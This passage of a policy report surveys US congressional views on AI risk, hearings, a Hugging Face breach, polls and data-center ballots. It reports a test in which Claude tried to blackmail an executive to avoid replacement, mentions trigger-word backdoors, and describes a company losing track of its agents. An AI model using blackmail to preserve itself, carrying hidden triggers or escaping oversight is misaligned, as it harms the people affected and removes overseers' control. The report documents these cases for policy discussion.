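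Members may oppose half of these proposals as useless even if they are terrified of losing control of AI, or support an off switch as a simple precaution even if they have doubts about extinction.

### A race with China

Ricketts compares the contest over AI with the race to the moon, but says the finish line is much less clear. He has said it may be AGI, or "human-level or greater machine cognition". Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, says winning matters as much as the dollar's role as the world's reserve currency. Rick Crawford, an Arkansas Republican, warns that the race is moving much faster than many people think.

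These members may expect AGI as firmly as Sanders does, but they differ from him on who would control it. If the country that builds AGI keeps control of it, the main danger is coming second, and every delay increases that danger. Winning would not protect Americans if nobody can control AGI, because an American system that escaped would endanger them too. Sanders told the Senate in February that a race to build an AI that destroys the planet is "not a race anyone should win".

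The moon comparison makes it easy to overlook the question of control, since rockets don't develop aims of their own. The dollar comparison is weak because a country can keep a reserve currency for generations, while a lead in AI may not last nearly as long. Beyer expects rivals to catch up with each American advance, as in any arms race.

The best argument for racing is that if the United States holds back, the only effect might be that another country builds advanced AI first. Beyer accepts part of this argument. He told the podcast that strict American rules would not work in the long run if China had none. He wants a treaty, while the members who talk only about winning want the United States to move faster. Much of their disagreement is about whether China would sign an agreement and keep it, and whether anyone could check. A safety advocate who spends a whole meeting with one of these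 members on extinction may never address the doubts about China that keep the member from agreeing.

People who agree that China is the danger can still disagree about what to do. Beyer recalled that the Biden administration tried to slow China's progress by withholding Nvidia's best chips, but President Trump decided to sell China some powerful ones.

Bruce Westerman, an Arkansas Republican, has said that humankind might have been better off without discovering AI, but that "the cat's out of the bag" and the race is on. He concludes that America has to win, though he is less hopeful about the technology than Beyer, who wants to constrain it.

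### Members who fear both

In June 2025, a House committee created to deal with competition from China held a hearing on why American AI must lead. Its top Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, played a clip from *The Matrix*, a film in which machines have enslaved people. He warned of a "rogue AI army" that had broken loose from human control, according to an account quoted in thezvi's *Congress Asks Better Questions*. He was telling the committee that an American system might also become an enemy.

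His remedy was a bill to require that AGI be aligned with human values and obey the laws that apply to people. But companies can comply only if they know how, and Bengio, in a statement Sanders quoted, says that "we still don't know" how to make sure machines won't turn against us. Until someone finds out, the requirement would either effectively ban AGI or depend on companies' promises that their systems comply.

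Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, has asked whether any country that lost control of its AI, "including our own", could produce an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. She pictures a runaway system as something like a new foreign power. Colleagues who work on defense and diplomacy may find that easier to grasp than a machine uprising, and it gives Washington and Beijing a common problem. She has said too little in public to show how firmly she believes this.

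Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who cosponsors the off-switch bill, is most interested in AI that does AI research. If AI systems speed up the development of their successors, a country could be surprised by a sudden jump in a rival's abilities or its own. He wants to invest in methods for understanding how AI systems reach their decisions and for controlling them. He has pointed out that Trump's AI plan named both as priorities, which lets a Republican support safety research without seeming to break with the president.

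Moran also insists that "we need AI to flourish", as Solender reported in September. His positions are consistent if you see the off switch as a way to make fast development safer. It is much less certain whether he would support anything that slowed American companies down.

### Harm to work, family and human dignity

Hawley told a Senate hearing in 2023 that he did not know whether AI would be like the printing press, which spread knowledge and power to ordinary people, or like the atom bomb. He has since sounded much surer, saying that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist." Transhumanism is the idea of using technology to take people beyond their natural limits. His argument is about how people should live, and it would still apply if every AI system did exactly what its makers wanted.

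This helps to explain his bills. The GUARD Act, which he and Blumenthal introduced, would protect children from chatbots. Their evaluation bill addresses national security, and he calls it "pretty modest" in Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*. It is modest compared with his language, because a program that tests advanced systems for security risks does little if the danger is that machines will replace people in work and friendship.

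Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, worries that democracies could collapse under the economic and spiritual effects of advanced AI. Sanders expressed a similar worry in February, when he asked what would happen to people who lost work that gave them meaning. A conservative Republican, a mainstream Democrat and a socialist therefore share this concern. They might agree on rules for chatbots or help for displaced workers long before they agree on the powers of a new federal department.

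Murphy and Hawley are concerned about AI taking millions of jobs. An off switch wouldn't help the people who lose them, because an owner who bought a system to replace workers wouldn't shut it down for doing so. Both senators have made statements that suggest they take AGI seriously, but an advocate who assumes they mean loss of control could propose a remedy that doesn't address their concern.

### Growth first, with light rules

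Tom McClintock, a California Republican, told NOTUS that AI could bring "a quantum leap in the quality of life for all mankind", and that the less government gets involved, the better. He treats government as the main obstacle, which fits his general view of how economies grow. It is unclear from his statement whether he has considered AGI and rejected the idea or never thought about it.

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, acknowledges more danger. He told Raw Story that AI is advancing exponentially, with enormous gains in productivity but also "very real downside risks". His priority, however, is preemption. Someone could agree with him about the risks and still want stronger rules, because the disagreement is about whether regulation would reduce the risks enough to outweigh its drawbacks.

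Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has thought about AI for longer than almost anyone in Congress. In high school he wanted to be an AI researcher, according to WTOP's *Road to Responsible AI* (2024). As chair of the bipartisan task force, he sorted the dangers by how soon they might arrive. He told Elkind (2024) that some medium-term and long-term threats "don't need to be acted on immediately", and that Congress could deal with short-term ones that year.

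His approach makes sense if Congress will have enough warning and can act quickly when it comes. Congress may not get enough warning, and its record of acting quickly is poor. Beyer said in May that Congress had acted on one of the task force's about 80 specific recommendations. Congress takes years to pass a bill, so it may need to start on one now even for a problem that looks years away.

Obernolte's proposals have moved in that direction. In February 2025 he was pressing for a select committee on AI, according to Axios' *What we're hearing* (2025). At a later hearing he called AI-enabled cyberattacks a growing threat that demanded constant vigilance, according to Tech Policy Press' *OSTP Director Kratsios Testifies on Trump AI Action Plan*. In 2026 he sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which includes independent audits of large developers. He still opposes a patchwork of state laws, and Beyer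 says he sympathizes with that argument. The two agree on the end goal, but Beyer thinks states should be free to act until Congress does.

### The case for doubting extreme warnings

The senior Democrat who told Solender that Jacob Coxon was wrong understandably trusts speakers less when they make extreme predictions. Members hear from many people who predict disaster if Congress ignores them, and most of those disasters never happen. A member without time to check each claim needs some way to discount the most extreme ones.

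The rule would also reject a correct warning about an extreme danger, because it counts the size of a claim against the person making it, regardless of the evidence. Coxon had given up his equity in Anthropic to speak out, and several people who still worked there publicly agreed with him. This makes it harder to dismiss him as someone looking for attention or money. It doesn't prove him right, because colleagues at one company share information and assumptions and can all make the same mistake.

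A lawmaker can also accept only part of Coxon's warning that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. They can think that date absurd but still believe a catastrophe is possible in 20 years, or accept that the builders are sincere but think they are mistaken. The ranking member told Solender that Congress needs "a better handle" on AI, so the member apparently thinks there is more to learn. An advocate might do better with such a person by starting with documented incidents and discussing human extinction later.

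Other doubters accept that AI is dangerous but think that talk of extinction distracts from harms people can already see. Concern about lost jobs or chatbots that mislead children doesn't depend on any prediction about superintelligence. These priorities are reasonable for a member who thinks the larger danger is remote. The argument is weaker if that danger is close, because protecting children from chatbots would do little to stop an AI system from attacking a hospital network, and Congress could pass rules for both.

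### Party leaders who have not committed themselves

**Mike Johnson.** Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries set up the bipartisan task force. Later, in September, the Speaker planned a vote on a bill about data centers but gave no sign of a wider effort to regulate AI, according to Solender. Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, described Johnson's attitude as "don't care", but he was speaking about an opponent two months before an election. Johnson's inaction could mean that he thinks the danger is small, thinks regulation would make things worse, or doesn't want a fight with the president.

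**Hakeem Jeffries.** Sources told Solender in September that Jeffries had not decided whether to create a select committee on AI if Democrats won, although Lieu had privately proposed one. Some members had objected that it might take work from existing committees, so his hesitation may have come from that dispute and had little to do with his view of AI.

**Chuck Schumer** held three closed briefings on AI for all senators and nine forums with outside guests during his last period as majority leader. He also argued that without government guardrails on AI in elections, "the lowest common denominator will prevail", FedScoop reported. But he has to find Republican votes, which gives him reasons to keep his options open on an off switch or a ban.

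The best evidence about **John Thune**, the Republican leader, dates from 2023, when he introduced a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. The bill would have had companies certify that their highest-risk AI systems met federal standards, and it mainly covered sensitive uses of AI, such as in critical infrastructure. It suggests that he doesn't object to all regulation, but it doesn't show what he thinks about losing control of an AI system.

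### Who gains and loses power in January

Lieu gains the most influence among the members who fear a loss of control, because his new post as caucus chair gives him a say in the House's agenda. Sanders is the ranking member of the Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions, so he could become its chair. He would then be well placed to hold hearings on AI and jobs, but a different committee would probably handle a ban on superintelligence.

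Republicans who favor growth or a race with China will lose their chairs. Cruz will no longer chair the Senate Commerce Committee. In the House, Guthrie will lose the chair of Energy and Commerce, Crawford that of Intelligence, and Obernolte that of the research and technology subcommittee. They will still be able to help or hurt bills that need Republican votes, but they won't be able to block hearings on them.

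Krishnamoorthi gave up his House seat to run for the Senate, so he leaves the House on 3 January. Another member would have to take up his AGI bill there.

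## What scientists, company insiders and incidents have told members

Krishnamoorthi warned of a "rogue AI army" in an opening statement, before any witness had spoken, so the hearing can't have convinced him. Private conversations may have played a part. Later that morning he questioned Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, about an experiment Clark had described to him at an earlier meeting. Such meetings rarely leave a record, and hearing records mix what members learned that day with what they already thought.

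### The June 2025 hearing

*Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), the official transcript of a hearing by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, lists 16 members present on 25 June 2025, eight from each party. They heard from Clark; Thomas Mahnken, a defense strategist; and Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who handles government affairs for the advocacy group AI Policy Network.

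Beall told the committee that the United States was in two races: the familiar contest with China for commercial and military advantage, and a race toward superintelligence. He called the second "humanity against time" because people might lose control of superintelligence no matter who built it. He asked Congress for a classified program to measure the risks of weaponization and loss of control. He also wanted a narrow dialogue with China if uncontrollable systems seemed close.

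Clark said that companies might be able to build AI far more capable than the systems available at the time by late 2026 or early 2027. He also described a test in which Anthropic gave its model Claude access to the emails of a fictional company. The emails implied that an executive was about to replace the model and was having an affair, and in some runs Claude tried to blackmail him. Clark stressed that the setup was extreme and that nobody had yet seen such behavior in the real world.

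Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked whether he should be worried. Clark said no, because companies do this research and publish it. Dunn then asked whether a Chinese system could behave well for months and then change. Clark said developers can plant hidden behavior that a trigger word sets off, and that his company would need about a month to test a model for such behavior. Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt a lot better.

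Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". The Transformer newsletter article *Washington is waking up to AGI* quoted this as one example of lawmakers grasping the risks of AGI. But the transcript shows that Johnson then turned to the danger of losing the race. "Okay. I get it. We have got to win," he said, and he asked whether it was risky to put data centers abroad. He seems to have feared China at least as much as a loss of control.

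Other members also responded to the testimony in different ways. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, wanted the urgency of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed something like a Geneva Convention. Tokuda saved her question about a runaway superintelligence for last, and thezvi noted that she left no time for an answer.

On the same day, Krishnamoorthi and the committee's Republican chair, John Moolenaar, introduced a bill to stop federal agencies from using Chinese and Russian AI models. Krishnamoorthi was still working on his AGI bill. Congress was deciding that week whether to block state AI laws. Moulton hoped colleagues would take note of Clark's advice to let states make their own rules until a federal framework existed.

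At least one member, Indiana Democrat André Carson, remembered the hearing mainly for China. He opened another hearing the following year by saying the earlier one had made clear that "the stakes of the AI competition with China could not be higher", according to his office's *Transcript*.

### The April 2026 roundtable

A House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable called "Artificial Intelligence and American Power" on 16 April 2026, nine days after Anthropic announced Mythos. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news account posted by Rep. Dave Min's office, names eight members, again evenly split between the parties. Their worries ranged from chatbots handling sensitive government data to AI systems refusing military orders on moral grounds.

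Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked the panel whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, founder of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank, said he didn't think AI would kill us. He still wanted the government to fund serious safety research because people need to know much more about how the models work. Beall, who was also there, warned that the country could lose its edge in AI if Congress ignored national security concerns.

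Crane, a conservative Republican, was willing to ask the question in front of colleagues, though that doesn't show he expected the answer to be yes. Eric Burlison, one of the doubtful names on the January list of members who take AGI seriously, used his time to compare one panelist's automated factories to *Star Trek* and ask how congressional districts could attract AI companies.

Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's top Democrat, said he had no faith that Congress would adopt sensible rules. The account mentions no bill or vote resulting from the discussion. The bipartisan letter about Mythos followed four weeks later, but it cites Anthropic's own findings, which probably did more to prompt it than the roundtable did.

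### The Hugging Face breach

In June 2025 Clark said that the most disturbing behavior had appeared only in experiments. That was no longer true after the breach of July 2026. NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026) quotes Hinton calling the breach a "little Chernobyl". Although it was not an AI uprising, it gave members real-world evidence, beyond forecasts and experiments, that a company could lose track of its own agents.

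Lieu and Moran already had a finished draft of their off-switch bill, and they introduced it within two days of OpenAI's disclosure. Sanders wrote to three AI companies in August. In September Josh Hawley told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee planned to investigate. He called the company's conduct "reckless" and asked 16 questions, with answers due by 1 October, according to LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

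The breach alone doesn't seem to have prompted a burst of statements like the one in September. The summer recess can't explain this, because members were still away when Coxon posted his warning. A break-in at a software platform may have looked like just another hacking story until someone from inside the industry said what it might lead to.

### Coxon and his colleagues

Coxon had worked for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, where he had spent only four months when he quit. On 8 September he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Another employee, Samuel Marks, said this could happen within a few years.

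Johnny Olszewski, a Maryland Democrat, told Solender that Congress should act urgently. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee. On 14 September Schumer demanded that all senators get a classified briefing on tests of the most capable systems, Chinese access to advanced chips, and AI-enabled attacks on US infrastructure.

LaCasse cites a report by the news site Semafor, based on anonymous sources, that Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were privately negotiating an AI safety bill, and that Coxon's resignation was a large part of the reason. The involvement of Cruz and Thune, both powerful Republicans, would be surprising because Cruz had until then been best known for wanting to override state laws, and Thune's last notable AI bill dated from 2023.

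But OpenAI was lobbying for a federal law in the same week. On 9 September it publicly called for mandatory national safety requirements and emailed congressional offices asking them to act. Three days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him. A Republican senator could have moved because Coxon frightened him, or because regulating AI had become safer once its biggest companies were asking for it. The negotiators had not published their bill by 15 September, so it was also unclear whether it would override state laws. Cruz might have taken part to secure such an override.

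### The closed briefing with Hinton, Tegmark and Cotra

Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported on 9 September that Sanders would hold a bipartisan briefing for senators. It took place a week later. The speakers were Hinton; Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group; and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, reported that Cotra had investigated the Hugging Face breach.

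The meeting was closed, as Fourlis (2026), in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, reported, so outsiders know it mainly from what people said afterwards.

Hinton said lawmakers had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to set limits. He pointed out that estimates of the time until superintelligence arrives had fallen from 30 or 50 years to a few. That is a good reason to prepare early, but forecasts that have changed so much could easily change again. His deadline would give the new Congress about nine months, a short time to pass any major bill.

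Sanders said after the briefing that he saw a growing sense of urgency among members, and Lieu said that people must control AI, not the reverse (Cumhuriyet, *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Geoffrey Hinton yapay zeka konusunda uyarıda bulundu*). Tegmark also thought lawmakers were taking the risk more seriously, and he wanted an "FDA for AI" (Cirrone, 2026, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*). All three had long been worried and wanted others to join them, so they are not the best judges of whether the briefing persuaded anyone. Sanders and Casar announced their bill for a ban a week later, but Sanders had promised it before the briefing.

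### Why members believe some sources more than others

A warning is more credible when the speaker would have been unlikely to give it if it were false. Coxon gave up equity to speak, and Hinton left Google in 2023 to talk freely about the risks. Neither seems to have had much to gain financially.

The colleagues who backed Coxon add less evidence than the same number of independent researchers would. Suppose a member thinks there is a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, and that a researcher is five times as likely to give such a warning if the danger is real as if it is not. Hearing Coxon should raise her estimate to about 5 percent. Counting Hubinger and Marks as two more independent warnings of the same strength would raise it to about 56 percent. But because the three were colleagues, an estimate near 5 percent would make more sense unless each had seen something the others had not.

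Clark is harder to assess, because an insider can know more than anyone else at a hearing and still have reasons not to say all of it. He told Congress about Claude's attempted blackmail, which was embarrassing for his company. But he also asked for tighter limits on chip sales to China, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. When Ro Khanna asked whether outside safety checks should be mandatory, Clark said it was too early and that government and industry should first agree on tests. thezvi, who shares Anthropic's concern about superintelligence, complained that Clark repeatedly held back things members needed to hear.

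Cotra helped investigate a real incident, so a senator who thinks predictions of extinction are absurd can still ask her what the agents did, how long OpenAI took to notice, and what would have stopped them.

Members also listen for signs of which side a speaker is on. At the June hearing Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican, asked Clark about possible conflicts of interest, noting that some of his colleagues had held influential roles in the Biden administration and at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded AI safety work. Clark answered that his company wanted to win the race and make reliable technology. Hinson's exchange with Beall was friendlier, though his warning about superintelligence was at least as stark as Clark's. Beall thanked her for saying "weaponize" instead of "misuse", and he had presented his proposals as a way to secure American dominance.

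Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, may similarly make it easier for some Republicans to worry about AI. On 15 September he spoke after Sanders at an event organized by the Future of Life Institute, saying "we're not doomers", but that the companies should not have carte blanche. According to WYSO's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026), he wanted Chinese nationals out of American AI laboratories, and the two men showed little agreement on how to regulate the technology. Republicans who follow Bannon may therefore worry more about AI without becoming more likely to vote for Sanders's bill.

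### Speakers who disagreed

Members heard few direct challenges to the extinction scenario at these events. One came from Atkinson, who runs a think tank and is not an AI scientist. All the speakers at Sanders's briefing were alarmed, as were all four on a panel he had convened in April. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) reported that everyone on that panel thought Hinton's estimate of the extinction risk was not overstated. Schumer's Senate forums in 2023 had a wider range of guests. A member who attended only the later events could easily overestimate how much AI researchers agree.

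More speakers objected to strict rules than disputed the danger. Mahnken told the June hearing that the United States might hamper itself by worrying about what could go wrong, and he suspected that nobody in China was having a similar conversation. The April panel suggests that some people there are. It included Zeng Yi, who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing and thinks current systems already pose catastrophic risks, and Xue Lan, who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance. Mahnken's argument depends on whether Beijing would slow its companies down, and their presence doesn't prove that it would.

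Mike Johnson accepts that AI needs guardrails but thinks companies should police safety themselves. In September he said that if Congress rushed to regulate in an emergency session, "we will lose the race to China". Parts of the industry had made a similar case for years. The American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta, spent a seven-figure sum in 2025 on ads supporting the proposed block on state AI laws.

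Beall and Clark answered this argument by pointing to what might happen after an accident. Beall said lax early oversight of nuclear energy had led to an accident, then to regulation so heavy that the country lost access to much of that energy. On this view, modest rules now protect the industry from harsh ones later. Their argument suits Republicans who dislike regulation, because they can accept it and still dislike regulation. It works only if the modest rules prevent the accident, or at least make Congress less likely to overreact to one.

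### New beliefs, or a reason to speak

Most of the members who responded most visibly in the summer and fall of 2026 had shown some concern about AI before.

| Member | Response in 2026 | Earlier record |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders | Organized the September briefing | Raised loss of control in February and convened a panel on it in April |
| Lieu and Moran | Introduced the off-switch bill after the breach | Draft dated eight days before OpenAI's disclosure; Moran had asked about self-improving AI in June 2025 |
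| Hawley | Announced an investigation of OpenAI | Wondered at a 2023 hearing whether AI would be like the atom bomb |
| Schumer | Demanded a classified briefing | Held closed briefings and forums as majority leader |
| Thune | Reportedly negotiated a safety bill | Sponsored a bill on high-risk AI in 2023 |
| Cruz | Reportedly negotiated the same bill | Mainly known for wanting to override state laws |

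The breach and Coxon's warning probably gave most members in the table a reason to speak, or a chance of being heard. Cruz is the most likely exception, but he may have changed his position without changing his beliefs about the danger. The table leaves out the dozens of less prominent members who spoke up in September. They may have changed their minds more often, because more of them had little earlier record on the issue.

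To predict future votes, it helps to know whether warnings change members' minds or mostly prompt members who are already worried to speak. If they change minds, the next incident could produce new supporters. Otherwise, the number of public supporters will level off once all the worried members have spoken.

Comparing each member's statements before and after September would help, but it would not distinguish a new belief from an old one the member had kept private. Anonymous surveys before and after a briefing would be better. It would also help to see whether members kept working on the subject after news coverage faded, especially when they lost something by doing so, such as a party leader's goodwill. Attendance at a briefing is weak evidence, because senators who choose to spend an hour with Hinton were probably already curious.

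Statistical work on timing could narrow the possibilities. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff tested whether the way the public talked about AI helped predict how federal policymakers later talked about it. He found that public attention came first for AI in general, but not for its ethical implications. Researchers could run the same kind of test on scientists' warnings and members' speeches. The test would show who spoke first, but not whether anyone had changed their mind. An event such as the Hugging Face breach could also influence both groups at once.

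### Stories and expert information in a field experiment

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) studied state legislators using random assignment, which avoids the problem of curious members choosing to attend. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. They ran the study in late 2021, according to their account, reposted by The Living Library.

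Some offices received an email with a story about AI, others received expert information, and a control group received background on the think tank. The emails presented AI policy as a matter of either technological competition or ethics. The researchers then recorded whether anyone clicked on a link to further material, registered for a webinar or attended it.

Expert information raised engagement by 28 percent over the control email, and stories raised it by 34 percent. These increases are relative, so if 100 in every 1,000 offices had responded to the control email, about 128 would have responded to expert information and 134 to a story. The researchers concluded that stories worked as well as expertise, and that the ethical and economic versions worked as well as each other.

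State legislatures with more staff and resources engaged more with the emails, and so did those in states with less experience of AI policy. LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) points out that this makes advocates' work harder, because the legislatures that most need outside information may be the least able to use it. Members of Congress have far more staff than most state legislators, which might make them more responsive to such emails, but they also receive far more emails of this kind.

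The experiment measured clicks, which show attention but not belief. An aide could have clicked without telling the legislator. The experiment also took place before ChatGPT existed, and neither version of the email was about human extinction. It supports the modest conclusion that someone who wants a legislator's office to read about AI needn't choose a technical report over the story of a person affected by AI. It doesn't show whether Coxon's story or Hinton's expertise did more to persuade senators.

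There doesn't seem to be a later experiment on lawmakers and AI. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, a more recent study with Daniel Schiff as corresponding author, examines how party divisions take hold on a new issue. It surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states and looked at debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois, but it did not randomly assign legislators to receive different information. Nobody appears to have run such an experiment on members of Congress, and it would be hard to do now because almost all of them have heard the warnings.

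## Voters, donors and the president

A member of Congress who believes people might lose control of AI may still vote against a safety bill if supporting it could make her lose the next election. Most voters wanted AI to develop more slowly, President Trump opposed slowing it down, and wealthy donors financed campaigns on both sides.

### What voters told pollsters

In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the pace was about right, and 8 percent said it was too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half said so about promoting innovation, and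 slightly fewer about competing with China.

Most Americans already thought AI was moving too fast well before the summer. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share at 63 percent in February, five months before the Hugging Face breach. The two polls aren't perfectly comparable, because 16 percent of Pew's respondents were unsure. But if opinion barely moved, it can't explain why dozens of members suddenly spoke up in September. Voters may have started to care more about AI, which a question about its speed doesn't measure.

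The size of the party gap is less certain. In the AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. In a YouGov (2026) poll at the end of May, the figures were 71 percent and 66 percent. Republicans may have moved toward Trump's position over the summer, or the two pollsters may have reached different people and offered them different answer choices. To find out, one pollster would need to have asked the same question both times.

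Few polls cover loss of control directly. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports one that did, a survey of 2,051 adults taken about a week after Jacob Coxon's warning. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger majority worried that people would use the models to harm others. But most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, and very few wanted to stop AI development completely. A member could cite this poll to support an off switch or to support developing AI faster than China.

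Voters also disagree about who should oversee AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65 percent of adults, including majorities in both parties, thought the government had done too little to regulate it. Yet Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported that when voters were asked whom they would trust with oversight, 28 percent chose the industry itself, 26 percent state governments and only 24 percent Congress. About four in ten people in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party on AI. A member who passes a safety law may therefore get less credit for it than the polls on regulation suggest.

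### Data centers on the ballot

Voters' more immediate complaint about AI in 2026 was the data centers that companies were building near their homes. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reported that in an NBC News exit poll, 23 percent of voters called data centers crucial to their vote for Congress, and another 33 percent called them a major factor. Seventy-six percent would oppose a new one in their community.

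*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the voters said "AI and data centers" had weighed heavily on their choice. If the question covered both, voters who feared for their jobs or for human survival could have given the same answer as voters angry about a substation, so it isn't clear how much the data centers themselves mattered.

Voters also readily call an issue a major factor. CBS News (2026) found that roughly nine in ten said this of government corruption, and about as many said it of the cost of living. When voters had to pick a single most important issue, the economy came first and the state of democracy second. Most Republicans opposed a data center in their area but still voted Republican, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

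The local ballots give firmer evidence because people were voting only on data centers. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counted 41 local measures on 3 November, and voters sided with tighter limits in 40 of them. They approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers, including five full bans and 12 partial ones, and defeated 13 that would have helped or endorsed data centers. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments.

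These results don't represent the whole country, since a town rarely holds such a vote unless a project has already caused a dispute. Many of the measures were also narrow. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) describes caps that apply only above 25 megawatts and pauses of 180 days. A company blocked from building in one Ohio township can build elsewhere and train the same AI system there.

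People's reasons for opposing data centers mostly have little to do with losing control of AI. Survey researchers reported in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) that 28 percent named the environment, 15 percent quality of life, 13 percent distrust of AI and 10 percent utility costs. But the CBS exit poll found that voters who expect AI to do more harm than good oppose local data centers, while those who expect it to help society are more open to them. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* argues that data centers have become a proxy for wider debates about the future, including inequality and the power of technology billionaires.

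A member of Congress, however, would need different remedies for the two concerns. She could satisfy many of these voters by making companies pay for their own electricity, but stopping an AI system that had escaped would take a separate measure, such as an off switch. Candidates understood that data centers were easier to campaign on. By early September campaigns and outside groups had spent more than $45 million on ads that mentioned data centers, according to an NPR analysis in MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026). In Ohio, Sherrod Brown spent millions calling Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers", as Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) reported, and won Husted's seat.

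### Do legislators vote as their constituents want?

Politicians can respond to public opinion only as they perceive it, and they often misjudge it. In *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites*, Broockman and Skovron (2018) asked 3,765 state-level politicians what their constituents thought about nine issues. Politicians in both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative policies, Republicans most of all. One likely reason is that Republican citizens had been especially likely to contact legislators, particularly Republican ones.

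The study didn't cover AI, so it doesn't show which way members misjudge opinion on it. But the same mechanism could apply. If residents who oppose a data center call more often than people who fear rogue AI, a member may conclude that nobody in her district thinks about loss of control.

Correcting a legislator's mistaken view of what constituents want can change a vote. In *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, Butler and Nickerson (2011) polled New Mexico voters about a spending proposal before the state legislature. They gave a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results from their own districts. Those legislators were more likely to vote the way their constituents wanted than the ones who received no results. Because the choice was random, the information itself probably caused the difference.

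One vote on state spending is weak evidence of what Congress will do about AI. Members of Congress have pollsters, and their party leaders press them harder on important bills. But the AI polls members see in the news are national, and few are likely to know the figures for their own district.

In *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?*, Matsusaka looked at many more votes and found a weaker role for public opinion. Some states let citizens force a referendum on a law that the legislature has just passed. He took 33 such laws in 10 states and compared 4,192 recorded votes by legislators with how each legislator's district later voted on the same law. Legislators agreed with the majority in their district 66 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if they had voted at random.

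Legislators' votes matched their district's opinion 92.9 percent of the time when their general ideology pointed the same way as that opinion, but only 27.9 percent of the time when it pointed the other way. Legislators in close districts were no more likely to follow their voters than those in safe ones, and legislators who could not run again voted much as before. Matsusaka concludes that elections work mainly by selecting people who already share the voters' outlook, and much less by making legislators afraid of losing their seats.

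District opinion still affected votes. He estimated that a legislator ideologically opposed to a law had about a 20 percent chance of voting for it if 40 percent of the district supported it, and about a 50 percent chance if 60 percent did. Changing the legislator's ideology from opposed to supportive had a larger effect, raising the chance by roughly 50 percentage points on average.

Matsusaka doubts that honest mistakes about what voters want explain much of the disagreement, because legislators often defied even lopsided majorities. In 2000 Alaska's legislature passed a wolf-hunting law that overrode a ban voters had approved less than four years earlier, so its members could hardly have misread the public. But his broader test is best at ruling out random errors. If Republicans consistently overestimate how conservative their districts are, as Broockman and Skovron found, they could misjudge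 opinion in a lopsided district too.

A more important limit for AI is that Matsusaka could compare ideology with district opinion only on laws that had a clear progressive or conservative lean. Regulation in general has such a lean, so members will probably follow their ideology when voting on a broad new regulator. The issue of losing control of AI may not have one yet, since about as many Republicans as Democrats were on the January list of members who take AGI seriously. A member with no ideological reason to support or oppose an off switch may pay more attention to voters, or to a colleague she trusts.

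If he is right about selection, the November election will affect AI policy mostly through the new members it elected. They include Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who wrote two of the most sweeping state AI laws. Both had help from donors who wanted stricter rules.

### Money on both sides

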